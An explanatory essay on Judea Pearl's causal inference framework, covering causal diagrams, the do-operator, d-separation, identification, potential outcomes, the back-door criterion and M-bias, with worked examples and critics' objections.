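# What Judea Pearl's causal framework can and cannot learn from observational data

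## Causal diagrams, interventions and identification

Causal inference is the study of what an action causes, as distinct from what tends to accompany it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the basis of one of its main frameworks in the mid-1990s. An investigator using the framework first writes down what causes what, usually as a diagram of arrows, then asks whether the diagram and records of what people did and what happened to them are enough to calculate the effect of an action. When they are, the mathematics gives a formula for the effect. Otherwise no such formula exists, and the investigator needs stronger assumptions, new measurements or an experiment.

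### Why the treated differ from the untreated

Observational data, such as hospital files and household surveys, record what happened when nobody assigned the treatment for the study. Who gets treated can depend on things that also affect the outcome. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) use the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and they would also be more likely to find work without the programme. A plain comparison of participants with everyone else therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effects of schooling and motivation. Schooling is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes them associated even if the treatment does nothing.

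In medicine the bias often runs the other way, because doctors treat the sickest patients first. Take some invented figures for 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, with the number who recovered in each group:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

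The treatment looks harmful across all patients, but it is associated with a recovery rate ten percentage points higher among mild cases and among severe cases. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients and only 20% of the untreated, which lowers the treated group's average recovery rate.

A randomized trial avoids the problem because the investigator assigns treatment by chance. Severity then cannot influence who gets treated, and the two groups are similar on average in severity and in everything else, measured or not. But trials are often not feasible. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) note in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that nobody can randomize the weather to study wildfires, and that even drug trials have problems when participants drop out, skip doses or misreport what they took.

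### A model with three variables

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable gets its value from its direct causes and from unmeasured factors. For the patients above, write Z for severity, X for treatment and Y for recovery:

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

X = f_X(Z, U_X)

Y = f_Y(Z, X, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the investigator has left out, such as the doctor's habits in U_X and the patient's constitution in U_Y. The functions can have any shape, and the investigator need not know them, but must specify which variables appear on the right-hand side of each equation. Those variables determine the one on the left, and not the reverse. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that ordinary algebra lacks this direction. An equation that gives a symptom as a multiple of a disease can be rearranged to give the disease as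 a multiple of the symptom. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright showed the direction by drawing arrows beside his equations.

The model's causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Such a diagram is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. By convention, the diagram omits the U terms if they are independent of one another. An investigator who suspects that two U terms share a source joins the variables those terms affect with a dashed double-headed arrow.

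The strong assumptions in a causal diagram are its missing arrows. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, whereas an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including zero, to be estimated from the data. The three-variable model has no arrow from recovery to treatment, so it assumes that doctors do not treat people because they are already getting better. It also has no double-headed arrow between treatment and recovery, which is a much bolder assumption because it means that nothing apart from severity affects both who gets treated and who recovers. If richer patients get the treatment more easily and also recover faster for other reasons, the diagram is wrong. Pearl stresses that the joint distribution of treatment and outcome cannot show whether such assumptions are true, so the investigator has to base them on other information.

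### Setting a variable and seeing it

The do-operator, written do(x), represents an outside intervention that sets X to the value x. Formally, the investigator replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this means erasing all the arrows that point into X. Severity still affects recovery, but it no longer affects who gets treated.

The change is easiest to follow in the probabilities. For a diagram without cycles whose U terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each factor being the probability of that variable given its direct causes:

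P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x,z)

Somebody who merely observes that X equals x restricts attention to the patients with that value, and gets

P(z, y|x) = P(z|x) P(y|x,z)

Somebody who sets X to x has removed the process that P(x|z) described. Striking out that factor gives the truncated factorization:

P(z, y|do(x)) = P(z) P(y|x,z)

The two results differ only in how they weight the severity groups. Observation weights each group by its share of the patients who had treatment x, and intervention weights it by its share of the whole population. In the table, when x is treatment, the severe group's weight is 80% under observation and 50% under intervention. If everyone were treated, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. If nobody were, it would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. The average causal effect is therefore a gain of ten percentage points, whereas the raw comparison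 showed a loss of fourteen. Comparing treated and untreated patients within levels of another variable, then averaging over those levels, is called adjustment.

The method is the same for larger models. It starts with one factor per variable and deletes the factor of every variable that the intervention sets. The formula is older than the do notation. Wang and two colleagues, one of whom is James Robins, trace it to a 1986 paper by Robins, who named it the g-formula.

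Reversing one arrow in the diagram reverses the conclusion drawn from the same table. If Z is severity a week after treatment began, the arrow runs from treatment to severity. Pearl and colleagues work through a case of this type with blood pressure measured at the end of a study. Treatment now has no causes in the diagram, so there is no factor P(x|z) to delete, and setting X gives the same distribution as observing it. Under this diagram, 58% and 72% are the right figures to compare, and the treatment does harm by making patients sicker. Because the thousand records are identical in both cases, choosing between the diagrams requires knowing when and how severity arose.

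Replacing one equation and keeping the rest requires assuming that the rest would not change. This assumption, called autonomy or modularity, can fail. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter how patients behave or how they report their symptoms, which changes the equation for the outcome. Pearl and colleagues give the example of a drug forced on someone with religious objections, which may work differently from the same drug taken willingly.

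### Paths, colliders and d-separation

A diagram also implies what the data should look like, and d-separation (the d is for "directional") is the rule for working this out. The rule applies to paths, which are sequences of arrows that join two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases in which it takes a given value. Whether a path transmits association depends on the variables along it and on which of them the investigator conditions on.

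In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. An example is a group of amateur runners whose hours at work reduce their hours of training, which determine their race times. Work hours and race times are associated, but the association disappears among runners who trained equally long if work affects race times only through training.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Among days with the same temperature, they are unrelated. In the three-variable model, severity is the common cause in a fork, so it confounds the comparison.

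A collider is a variable on a path into which two of the path's arrows point, and conditioning on it has the opposite effect. Pearl and colleagues describe two fair, independent coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. Among tosses where the bell rang, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 2/3, but it falls to 1/2 if the second coin is known to be heads. Conditioning on the bell, their common effect, has made the coins dependent. Conditioning on a variable further downstream has the same effect in weaker form. If an unreliable witness reports every ring, and also reports a ring half the time when there was none, the chance that the first coin shows heads given a report is 4/7, and it again falls to 1/2 if the second coin is known to be heads.

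A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider, with neither the collider nor any variable downstream of it in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them, and they are independent given S in any data the model can produce, whatever its functions are. If S leaves a path open, the two variables are usually dependent given S, but not in every model. Effects along two paths may cancel, an arrow may have zero strength, or the first variable in a chain may change the second only in ways that don't affect the third.

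In the three-variable model, two paths connect treatment and recovery, the direct arrow and the fork through severity. Conditioning on severity blocks the fork and leaves the arrow, so the remaining association is the effect of treatment. But because an arrow joins every pair of variables in this diagram, d-separation implies no independence that records on X, Y and Z could contradict. Reading the ten-point gain as causal therefore depends entirely on the diagram's assumptions.

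### Identification and estimation

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. The investigator keeps the same diagram but has only the bottom row of the table, where 58% of treated patients and 72% of untreated patients recovered. The model already described, in which treatment raises recovery by ten points, produces those figures. So does a model in which severity has no influence on anything and treatment lowers recovery by fourteen points. Both models fit the diagram, since an arrow may have zero strength. They also generate exactly the same records of treatment and recovery, so adding more patients would not help the investigator choose between them.

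Pearl defines a causal quantity as identifiable, under a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the distribution of the observed variables must also agree on that quantity. Identification means showing that this holds, normally by deriving a formula that contains only observed variables. If severity is recorded, the truncated factorization gives such a formula. If some common causes are unmeasured, other variables may still make identification possible. The back-door and front-door criteria are graphical tests for two such situations, and do-calculus provides three rules for deriving formulas more generally.

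Estimation follows identification and means calculating the formula from a finite, imperfect sample. Counting is enough when there is one two-valued confounder, but thirty of them have over a billion combinations of values, nearly all absent from any real data set, so the investigator has to use regression, matching, weighting or some mixture. Estimation also needs both treated and untreated people at every level of the confounders. If doctors treated every severe case, the records would not show what happens to severe cases without treatment. A larger sample reduces the error in estimation but does not correct a faulty identification.

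Pearl's own contribution is almost entirely to identification. The economist Guido Imbens complains in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) that Pearl's books contain little about how to arrive at a model or how to estimate anything once identification has produced a formula. In econometrics, he says, modelling, identification and estimation typically go together.

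### Potential outcomes

Imbens uses the other common notation, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed. Its basic object is the potential outcome Y(x), the outcome a unit would have under treatment x. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and the causal effect for that patient is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of the two, so they mostly estimate averages over a population and treat the other outcome as missing data.

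Two assumptions, consistency and ignorability, connect potential outcomes to recorded data. Consistency means that a patient who received x shows the outcome Y(x). This requires a well-defined treatment, so "the effect of obesity" is problematic because there are many ways of being or becoming obese. Researchers also usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes, an assumption that fails for vaccines. Ignorability means that, within levels of the measured variables, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Given consistency and ignorability, the derivation takes three steps.

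P(Y(x)=y) = Σ_z P(Y(x)=y|z) P(z), by ordinary probability

= Σ_z P(Y(x)=y|x,z) P(z), by ignorability

= Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z), by consistency

The last line is the adjustment formula that the truncated factorization gave. The two derivations agree because, in a structural causal model, Y(x) is the value of Y after X = x replaces the equation for X, so here Y(x) = f_Y(Z, x, U_Y). Among patients of equal severity, treatment varies only with U_X and the potential outcome only with U_Y, so ignorability holds if U_X and U_Y are independent.

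Pearl and Imbens disagree about which notation makes the assumptions easier to judge. Pearl doubts that even an expert can judge, in a real situation, whether a hypothetical outcome is independent of the treatment received, and thinks people are far better at judging whether one thing causes another. Imbens replies that some assumptions economists rely on, such as that a treatment never moves anyone's outcome in the wrong direction, are easier to express as potential outcomes. In *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), Pearl answers that a structural model already contains potential outcomes and can express these assumptions in the same way. Wang and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and often translatable into one another, as the derivation above shows for this example.

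### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels, which his short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out in a table. Association concerns what seeing one thing suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention concerns what an action would do, for example whether taking aspirin would stop my headache. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. If I took aspirin and my headache stopped, I might ask whether it would have stopped without the aspirin. Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads instead of tails makes no difference to your expected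 winnings, since the chances are equal. Given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge of the associations leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of the interventions leaves some counterfactual questions open. A causal diagram can supply part of the missing information.

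## What Pearl claims, and how he is misread

Pearl's central claim is that an investigator who supplies causal assumptions and data gets either a causal answer or a finding that the assumptions are too weak to give one. Many readers overlook the need for assumptions. Some admirers expect his methods to find causes in raw data, while some critics fault him for promising this. Pearl is partly to blame, because he is careful to state that assumptions are needed in his technical papers and on his blog but sometimes leaves this out when he writes for the public.

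### Assumptions in, answers out

In January 2018 Igor Mandel, a reader of Pearl's blog, asked whether one could use a causal diagram to distinguish variables that affect an outcome from variables that merely correlate with it. Pearl (2018) replied in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?* that no method could do so without further assumptions, and quoted the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "No causes in – no causes out".

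When Mandel hesitated, Pearl gave a proof. Suppose someone has a criterion for deciding from the joint distribution of X and Y that X affects Y. Pearl can build a model in which Y affects X instead, adding unmeasured variables if necessary, and set its probabilities to produce the same distribution. The criterion must give the same result for both models, so it is wrong for one of them.

For example, if the hospital has lost its notes on severity, the remaining records of the thousand patients fit two models equally well. In the first, treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 72% to 58%. In the second, treatment does nothing. 650 patients were going to recover anyway, and doctors who noticed early signs of recovery treated only 290 of them, along with 210 of the other 350. Treating everybody would give a recovery rate of 58% under the first model and 65% under the second.

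Pearl uses this limit to separate statistical assumptions from causal ones. An assumption is statistical if an investigator can express it in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables. Any other assumption counts as causal. In *Judea Pearl* (2018), an interview with Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine, he describes asking doubters to write a mathematical expression for "the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise". Ordinary probability can express how often crowing and sunrise occur together, but it has no symbol for one causing the other.

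Social scientists use a form of structural causal model called a structural equation model, usually with linear equations. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, call such a model an inference engine. The investigator puts in qualitative causal assumptions and data, and gets out quantitative causal conclusions and measures of how well the data fit whatever the assumptions imply about them. If the assumptions are too weak to answer the question, the investigator learns that instead. Pearl told Mandel that this was less than a naive inquirer hopes for but much better than giving up.

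*The Book of Why* (2018), the popular account Pearl wrote with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, sets the same condition. It draws the engine as a flowchart that ends in an answer, such as that a drug lengthens the lives of diabetic patients by 30%, plus or minus 20%. Pearl and Mackenzie promise this answer only "if our model is correct and our data are sufficient". David Hand, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, later asked Pearl whether the whole calculus therefore depended on the accuracy of the diagram. "Of course," Pearl answered in *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference* (2020). He added that every causal inference depends on its assumptions in this way, and that investigators can only choose whether to display them or bury them.

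Pearl traces this position to Sewall Wright, a geneticist who used arrow diagrams alongside his equations. In 1922 Henry Niles accused Wright of confusing association with causation. As Bollen and Pearl recount, Wright replied that he had "never made the preposterous claim" that his method was a general formula for deducing causes. In 1921 he had described it as a way to combine correlations with what the investigator already knew about causes. Where that knowledge was uncertain, the investigator could still use the method to work out the logical consequences of a hypothesis.

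### Theorems, forecasts and salesmanship

Some of Pearl's public statements are much bolder. On page 141 of *The Book of Why* he reports an almost universal consensus, at least among epidemiologists, philosophers and social scientists, that confounding has a causal solution and that diagrams are a "complete and systematic way" to find it. Aronow and Sävje (2020) quote the passage in their review of the book and reject it.

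The word "complete" rests on a theorem. Given a diagram, and no assumptions about the shape of the functions, do-calculus can derive a formula for every causal effect that has one. But the theorem starts from a diagram that somebody has already justified, and for many diagrams no formula exists. Pearl's own later remarks contradict the claim of consensus. He told Hand in 2020 that diagrams were "still a taboo" in mainstream statistics and that epidemiology was the exception. Economists are a large share of the social scientists who were said to agree, yet in his reply to Imbens that year Pearl complained that not one paper in econometrics had acknowledged structural causal models as an alternative to potential outcomes.

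On page 140, Pearl writes that there is no need to put randomized trials on a pedestal, since the "so-called gold standard" gets its legitimacy from more basic principles. This follows logically from his theory. When a coin toss assigns treatment, the diagram has no arrows from the patient's circumstances to treatment. A trial is then one of many cases in which a diagram makes an effect identifiable.

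An investigator who assigned treatment by coin toss knows why those arrows are missing, whereas one who has only hospital files must argue that they are, so a study of the files is not necessarily as trustworthy as a trial. The philosopher Tim Maudlin blurs this difference in a mostly favourable 2019 review for Boston Review, where he writes that do-calculus can provide "equally strong tests" without any intervention, as long as the initial causal model is accurate. With an accurate model, the formula would indeed give the same number as a perfect trial, but the evidence is equally strong only for somebody who is as sure of the model as of the coin toss. When Hand asked whether randomization was still the gold standard, Pearl said, "It is," then listed problems with real trials, such as recruits who differ from the people the treatment is meant for.

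Pearl's remarks about the future of trials are forecasts. In the Amstat News interview he predicts a "continuous erosion" of their supremacy and calls observational studies "serious contenders". On page 231 of the book he says the front-door method may one day become a "serious competitor" to trials. No theorem could establish either prediction, because both depend on how often investigators can find and defend a suitable diagram. In the interview Pearl concedes that observational studies depend on assumptions that somebody must defend on scientific grounds. But he also describes the new methods as free from the problems that trials have with ethics, cost and external validity (whether a result holds for other people). His claim about external validity is too strong. A hospital's files, for example, cover only the people who came to that hospital, and applying the result elsewhere takes further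 assumptions.

The promotional copy goes further. The back cover of the Penguin edition of Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* says that thanks to Pearl "we now have a precise answer" to the question of what causation is, if it is not correlation. Pearl has given a precise answer to the narrower question of what it means, within a stated model, to set a variable from outside. On his web page for the book, Mackenzie promises that it will replace "Of course we can't answer that question" with "Of course we can!", though a few lines earlier he writes that data can never answer such questions without causal hypotheses. A reader who remembers only the slogan will take away the opposite of the argument. The book also attacks statistics as a "model-blind" enterprise. This is polemical history, which the statistician Andrew Gelman angrily disputes in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*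 (2019), and none of the mathematics depends on it.

### Correlations, arrows and Bayesian networks

A diagram can turn a correlation into an effect only by adding assumptions, which it expresses through missing arrows. The hospital table, for example, gave a ten-point gain only because the investigator assumed that nothing apart from severity influenced both treatment and recovery. Yet the most common hope among people drawn to Pearl's work is that it extracts causes from correlations alone. Pearl says that thousands of researchers have asked him versions of Mandel's question, believing that the new tools can do what the old ones could not. Mandel himself insisted that science had a duty to separate fake causes from true ones by looking at the data, "for there is no other way around".

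Mandel's example also illustrates the more specific mistake of treating an arrow in a diagram as evidence for the effect it depicts. He imagined a researcher who wants to know what gives food its calories but has never heard of fat or protein. She draws arrows from carbohydrate, water and fibre to calories, runs a regression, gets non-zero coefficients for all three, and concludes that the data confirm her diagram.

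A simplified version shows how badly this can go. Suppose every 100-gram portion of food consists of w grams of water, c of carbohydrate and f of fat, and that carbohydrate supplies 4 calories per gram, fat 9 and water none. Then

calories = 4c + 9f, and f = 100 − w − c, so

calories = 900 − 9w − 5c.

If the researcher measures only water and carbohydrate, her regression fits perfectly, but its coefficients are −9 calories per gram of water and −5 per gram of carbohydrate. These are wrong because she left fat out of the diagram. Fat affects the calories and varies with the other two ingredients, so their coefficients absorb its effect.

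Pearl replied to Mandel that causal inference has to begin with "a model of reality, not with a model drawn by a confused researcher". He explained to Hand that an arrow X → Y represents the capacity of Y to respond to changes in X. Drawing the arrow asserts this capacity but provides no evidence for it. This corrects the misreading but does little to help the researcher, who does not know that she is confused. Mandel replied that everybody is confused in this sense, and that nobody gets a signal from nature when a diagram is wrong.

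Another mistake is to think that any Bayesian network is a causal model. A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents a joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable given the variables whose arrows point to it. Pearl developed these networks in the 1980s to help computers reason under uncertainty, and he made this mistake himself. He writes in the book that he once considered causality "a subservient concept", a convenient shorthand for probabilistic dependence. The arrows in his networks usually ran from causes to effects, but he and his colleagues attributed this to habit.

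To see the difference, take a barometer reading b, the atmospheric pressure p, and whether a storm follows, s. One network has the arrows barometer → pressure → storm, and another has barometer ← pressure → storm. Their products are

P(b) P(p|b) P(s|p) and P(p) P(b|p) P(s|p).

These are equal, because P(b) P(p|b) and P(p) P(b|p) are two ways of writing P(b, p). Either network therefore gives the same storm forecast from a barometer reading, and no quantity of weather records could favour one over the other. Now suppose somebody pushes the needle to b by hand. Deleting the barometer's factor from each product leaves

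P(p|b) P(s|p) and P(p) P(s|p).

The chain implies that pushing the needle changes the chance of a storm, while the fork implies that it does not. A network becomes causal only when the investigator adds the claim that deleting a factor correctly describes an intervention. In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), Pearl calls a network with this added claim a causal Bayesian network and notes that randomized trials can test it.

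### Is the method circular?

A commenter on Pearl's exchange with Mandel, signing as Haoqi, described a chicken-or-egg problem: deciding whether X causes Y by do-calculus requires the causal graph, but anyone who has the graph already knows the answer. Mandel had complained of a "vicious circle", and Pearl admits in the Amstat News interview that the demand for causal assumptions "sounds circular".

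The analyst assumes which arrows are absent and calculates the size and sign of the effect, so the reasoning is not circular. In the hospital diagram, the arrow from treatment to recovery leaves open whether treatment helps, harms or does nothing. Suppose the table had shown 80% of treated and 90% of untreated patients recovering among mild cases, and 40% against 50% among severe cases. Using the same diagram, the analyst would then have calculated that treatment lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points instead of raising it. Haoqi is right only when the analyst leaves out the arrow from treatment to recovery, because the effect is then zero by assumption and "calculating" it would be circular. Anyone who wants to find out whether treatment works has to draw that arrow.

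A linear equation makes the division of labour explicit. Let X be the number of weeks somebody spends in job training and Y the person's later weekly earnings, with

Y = βX + ζ,

where β is the effect of one more week and ζ stands for everything else that influences earnings. Taking the covariance of each side with X gives

Cov(X, Y) = β Var(X) + Cov(X, ζ).

The data give Cov(X, Y) and Var(X), which leaves one equation with two unknowns, the effect β and Cov(X, ζ), the covariance between training and the omitted causes. Suppose Var(X) is 4 and Cov(X, Y) is 40. If the analyst assumes that Cov(X, ζ) is zero, which means drawing no double-headed arrow between X and Y, then β is 10 and each week of training adds $10 to weekly earnings. But perhaps motivated people train for longer and would earn more anyway. If Cov(X, ζ) is 40, the same data imply that training has no effect, and if it is 60,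 each week of training lowers weekly earnings by $5. A false premise about the omitted causes therefore makes the conclusion about training false, but the argument is not circular, because the premise and the conclusion are about different things.

The zero covariance, like a missing arrow, is a strong assumption because it picks one value out of infinitely many. Bollen and Pearl suggest that some defenders of structural equation models may have contributed to critics' misunderstanding of the role of causal assumptions by arguing for the arrows they had drawn instead of attending to the coefficients and covariances they had set to zero.

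Notation has added to the confusion, because a regression equation looks exactly like the structural equation above. A regression on these data would have a slope of 10 whatever the truth about motivation, because regression defines its error term as whatever the best-fitting line leaves unexplained, which is uncorrelated with X by construction. In a structural equation, ζ consists of real causes such as motivation, and whether they are correlated with training is a fact about the world. A critic who mistakes a structural equation for a regression will see no causal assumption in it and will ask how it led to a causal conclusion.

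A better objection in Mandel's complaint than circularity is that a researcher can begin with a wrong diagram and never find out. Bollen and Pearl say that causal assumptions come from the design of the study, earlier research, the order of events and general scientific knowledge. They also admit that it is rare for every assumption in a model to go unchallenged. Aronow and Sävje consider choosing a valid model the central problem of causal inference.

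### The charge of claiming to discover causes

Bollen and Pearl collect later versions of Niles's accusation, including a 1985 review in which Jan de Leeuw accused people who use causal language in linear models of committing the fallacy "after this, therefore because of this". In 2001 the sociologist John Goldthorpe wrote that people regard causal path analysis as a "means of inferring causation directly from data". Richard Berk objected in 2004 that data analysis by itself can only summarise conditional distributions, which is Pearl's own premise.

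In *The Book of Why*, Pearl calls it "Niles' mistake" to think that causal analysis aims to find the causes of Y from scratch. That task is causal discovery, and he credits Wright with seeing that it was much harder and perhaps impossible. The book is about how to represent plausible causal knowledge, combine it with data and answer practical questions. Pearl has also worked on procedures that infer some arrows from data, but these need their own causal assumptions.

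Bollen and Pearl defend the methodologists better than they defend the people who use the methods. They quote Otis Dudley Duncan, who brought path analysis into sociology with a 1966 paper stating that it "does not purport to be a method for discovering causes". That shows what the inventors and textbook writers intended, but some critics were complaining about how the methods were used. Diana Baumrind objected in 1983 to an explosion of studies that drew causal conclusions from correlational data. Mandel says that as a researcher and reviewer he has seen hundreds of models in which researchers took a non-zero coefficient as confirmation.

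### Maudlin on front doors and counterfactuals

Maudlin's review avoids these mistakes. He sees that data yield causal information only when combined with causal hypotheses. As an example, he supposes that red cars have more accidents than others. Other drivers may misjudge the distance of a red car, or people who buy red cars may drive more. Only the first explanation would give a buyer a reason to avoid red. If the second is right, the correlation should disappear among people who drive the same distance, so data can count against that hypothesis once someone has thought of it.

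He makes a technical slip when he describes front-door paths as paths with colliders. In the book, a front-door path follows the arrows forward from treatment to outcome, as when smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer. A path with a collider is blocked by default.

Maudlin's main disagreement with Pearl is about separating interventions from counterfactuals. If you are holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor, you keep hold of it because you foresee that it would break if you let go. Maudlin argues that you are afterwards committed to the counterfactual that it would have broken if you had let go. He thinks nobody can reason about actions without reasoning about counterfactuals, so Pearl's hierarchy has one level too many.

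Pearl answers that an intervention can be phrased as a counterfactual but need not be. For averages over a population, erasing arrows in the causal diagram is enough. But some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's death, cannot be expressed with the do-operator. Maudlin's lamp example does not show this difference because the lamp is certain to break, so the general rule settles the individual case.

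When outcomes are uncertain, the general rule may not settle what would have happened to a particular patient. Suppose a large, perfect trial finds that half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anybody. Or it may cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered. Repeating the trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, since both would produce a 50% recovery rate in each group. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it in the first case, and would have stayed ill in the second.

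## How the back-door and front-door criteria give answers without do-calculus

In many practical cases, an investigator can get a formula from a causal diagram without do-calculus by using one of two simpler graphical tests. The back-door criterion picks out sets of measured variables that are sufficient for adjustment. The front-door criterion uses a variable that lies between treatment and outcome, and it can work even when the confounder is unmeasured. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states both as theorems before introducing do-calculus, and their proofs need only the truncated factorization and ordinary probability.

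### The back-door criterion and its proof

A back-door path from treatment X to outcome Y starts with an arrow pointing into X. In the hospital diagram, the only one is treatment ← severity → recovery. An open back-door path carries association that is not an effect of X, while the paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the effect. The aim is therefore to block every back-door path and leave the forward paths alone.

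A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

1. Z contains no descendant of X, meaning no variable that X affects directly or through other variables.
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then identifiable, and the adjustment formula gives it:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

For the three-variable hospital diagram, the proof takes one step from the truncated factorization. Deleting the factor P(x|z) is the same as dividing the joint distribution by it, so

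P(z, y|do(x)) = P(z, x, y) / P(x|z) = P(z) P(y|x,z)

Summing over z gives the formula. With the direct causes of X in place of severity, the same division works in any acyclic diagram whose U terms are independent. Pearl points out in his 2009 survey that anyone who has measured the direct causes of X in such a model can calculate the effects of X, however complicated the model is.

Direct causes can be hard to measure, though. Suppose doctors choose the treatment by how ill a patient looks, which depends on severity but isn't recorded. The back-door path is now treatment ← appearance ← severity → recovery. Adjusting for severity is enough because it blocks this path, even though severity now affects treatment only indirectly.

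To prove that any set satisfying the criterion will do, Javidian and Valtorta (2018), in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*, follow an argument that Pearl published in 1993. They add a variable F to the diagram, with a single arrow from F to X. When F is idle, X responds to its usual causes. When F takes the value do(x), it forces X to equal x. An intervention on X thus becomes an ordinary observation of F in the enlarged diagram, and the rules of probability give

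P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|z, F=do(x)) P(z|F=do(x))

The two conditions reduce this to the adjustment formula. Because F can affect other variables only through X, F and Z are independent if Z contains no descendant of X, so the last factor is P(z).

In the other factor, F=do(x) already implies that X equals x, so adding x to the conditions changes nothing. Conditioning on X blocks every path from F to Y that leaves X along an outgoing arrow. It opens X on paths that continue through another arrow pointing into X, because X is a collider there, but the rest of each such path is a back-door path from X to Y, which Z blocks. Y therefore does not depend on F given x and z, and the factor equals P(y|x,z).

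### One table, two diagrams

The first condition explains why reversing one arrow in the hospital diagram changes the sign of the effect. When severity is measured before treatment, it satisfies the criterion, and adjusting for it gives the gain of ten percentage points. When severity is measured a week after treatment began, it is a descendant of treatment, so the condition excludes it. No back-door path remains in that case, so the raw loss of 14 points is the effect.

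Under this second diagram, the loss has two parts. At either level of severity, treatment raises the recovery rate by ten points. But it also raises the share of severe cases from 20% to 80%, and severe cases are 40 points less likely to recover than mild ones. The total is

10 − 0.6 × 40 = −14

An analyst who adjusted for severity would report only the ten-point part, the effect of treatment with severity held fixed. A hospital that relied on that figure would adopt a treatment that lowers its recovery rate.

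### How adjustment can create bias

Excluding the consequences of treatment is not always enough. Some variables that precede treatment also do harm when an analyst adjusts for them.

Take an invented group of 1,000 people, some of whom take a vitamin supplement that does nothing. Half of the group worry about their health and half have a chronic illness, and the two are independent. Of the worriers, 80% take the supplement, against 20% of the others. A year later, 40% of the ill are in good health, against 80% of the rest. Before anyone started on the supplement, everybody who was worried or ill had visited a doctor, and nobody else had. The only path between supplement and health is

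supplement ← worry → doctor's visit ← illness → health

The expected numbers in good health after a year are as follows:

| | Took the supplement | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Had visited a doctor | 260 of 450 (58%) | 140 of 300 (47%) |
| Had not visited a doctor | 40 of 50 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Everybody | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The bottom row correctly shows no effect. The doctor's visit is a collider, so it blocks the path unless an analyst adjusts for it. Adjusting opens the path and produces an 11-point advantage among the visitors. Averaged over visitors and non-visitors, the supplement then appears to improve the chance of good health by about eight points.

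The false benefit arises because a visitor who wasn't worried must have been ill. Most of the 300 visitors who did not take the supplement weren't worried, and 250 of the 300 were ill. Of the 450 visitors who took it, 250 were ill. The analyst is comparing a sicker group with a healthier one, although the two groups were equally healthy before the adjustment.

Methodologists call this M-bias, because the diagram looks like the letter M when worry and illness are at the top. Huber (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, says the analyst can avoid it by leaving the collider out or by adjusting for it together with at least one of its two causes. For instance, the false benefit disappears among visitors who worry, because those who take the supplement are no less likely to be ill than those who do not.

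Without a diagram, this mistake is easy to make because the visit came before the supplement and is associated with both treatment and outcome. Among people who had seen a doctor, 60% took the supplement and 53% were in good health a year later, compared with 20% and 80% among the others. Many textbooks have told researchers to look for confounders by checking for such associations. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) reports that diagrams reveal previously unnoticed shortcomings in the traditional criteria when a study has several potential confounders.

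Pearl warns against conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible, which he describes as the prevailing practice. Researchers often do this with propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of treatment given the measured variables. The scores make the adjustment formula easier to calculate when there are many variables, but they don't remove bias if those variables fail the back-door criterion.

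The warning is correct, but M-bias is often small because it passes along four links. In a linear model where every variable has a variance of one, the false effect is roughly the product of the four coefficients. If each is 0.3, adjusting for the collider gives an error of about 0.008. Failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder with two links of 0.3 gives an error of 0.09, about eleven times as large. The supplement example produced a noticeable bias because its links were strong. Researchers who cannot tell whether a variable is a confounder or only a collider will often risk less by adjusting for it.

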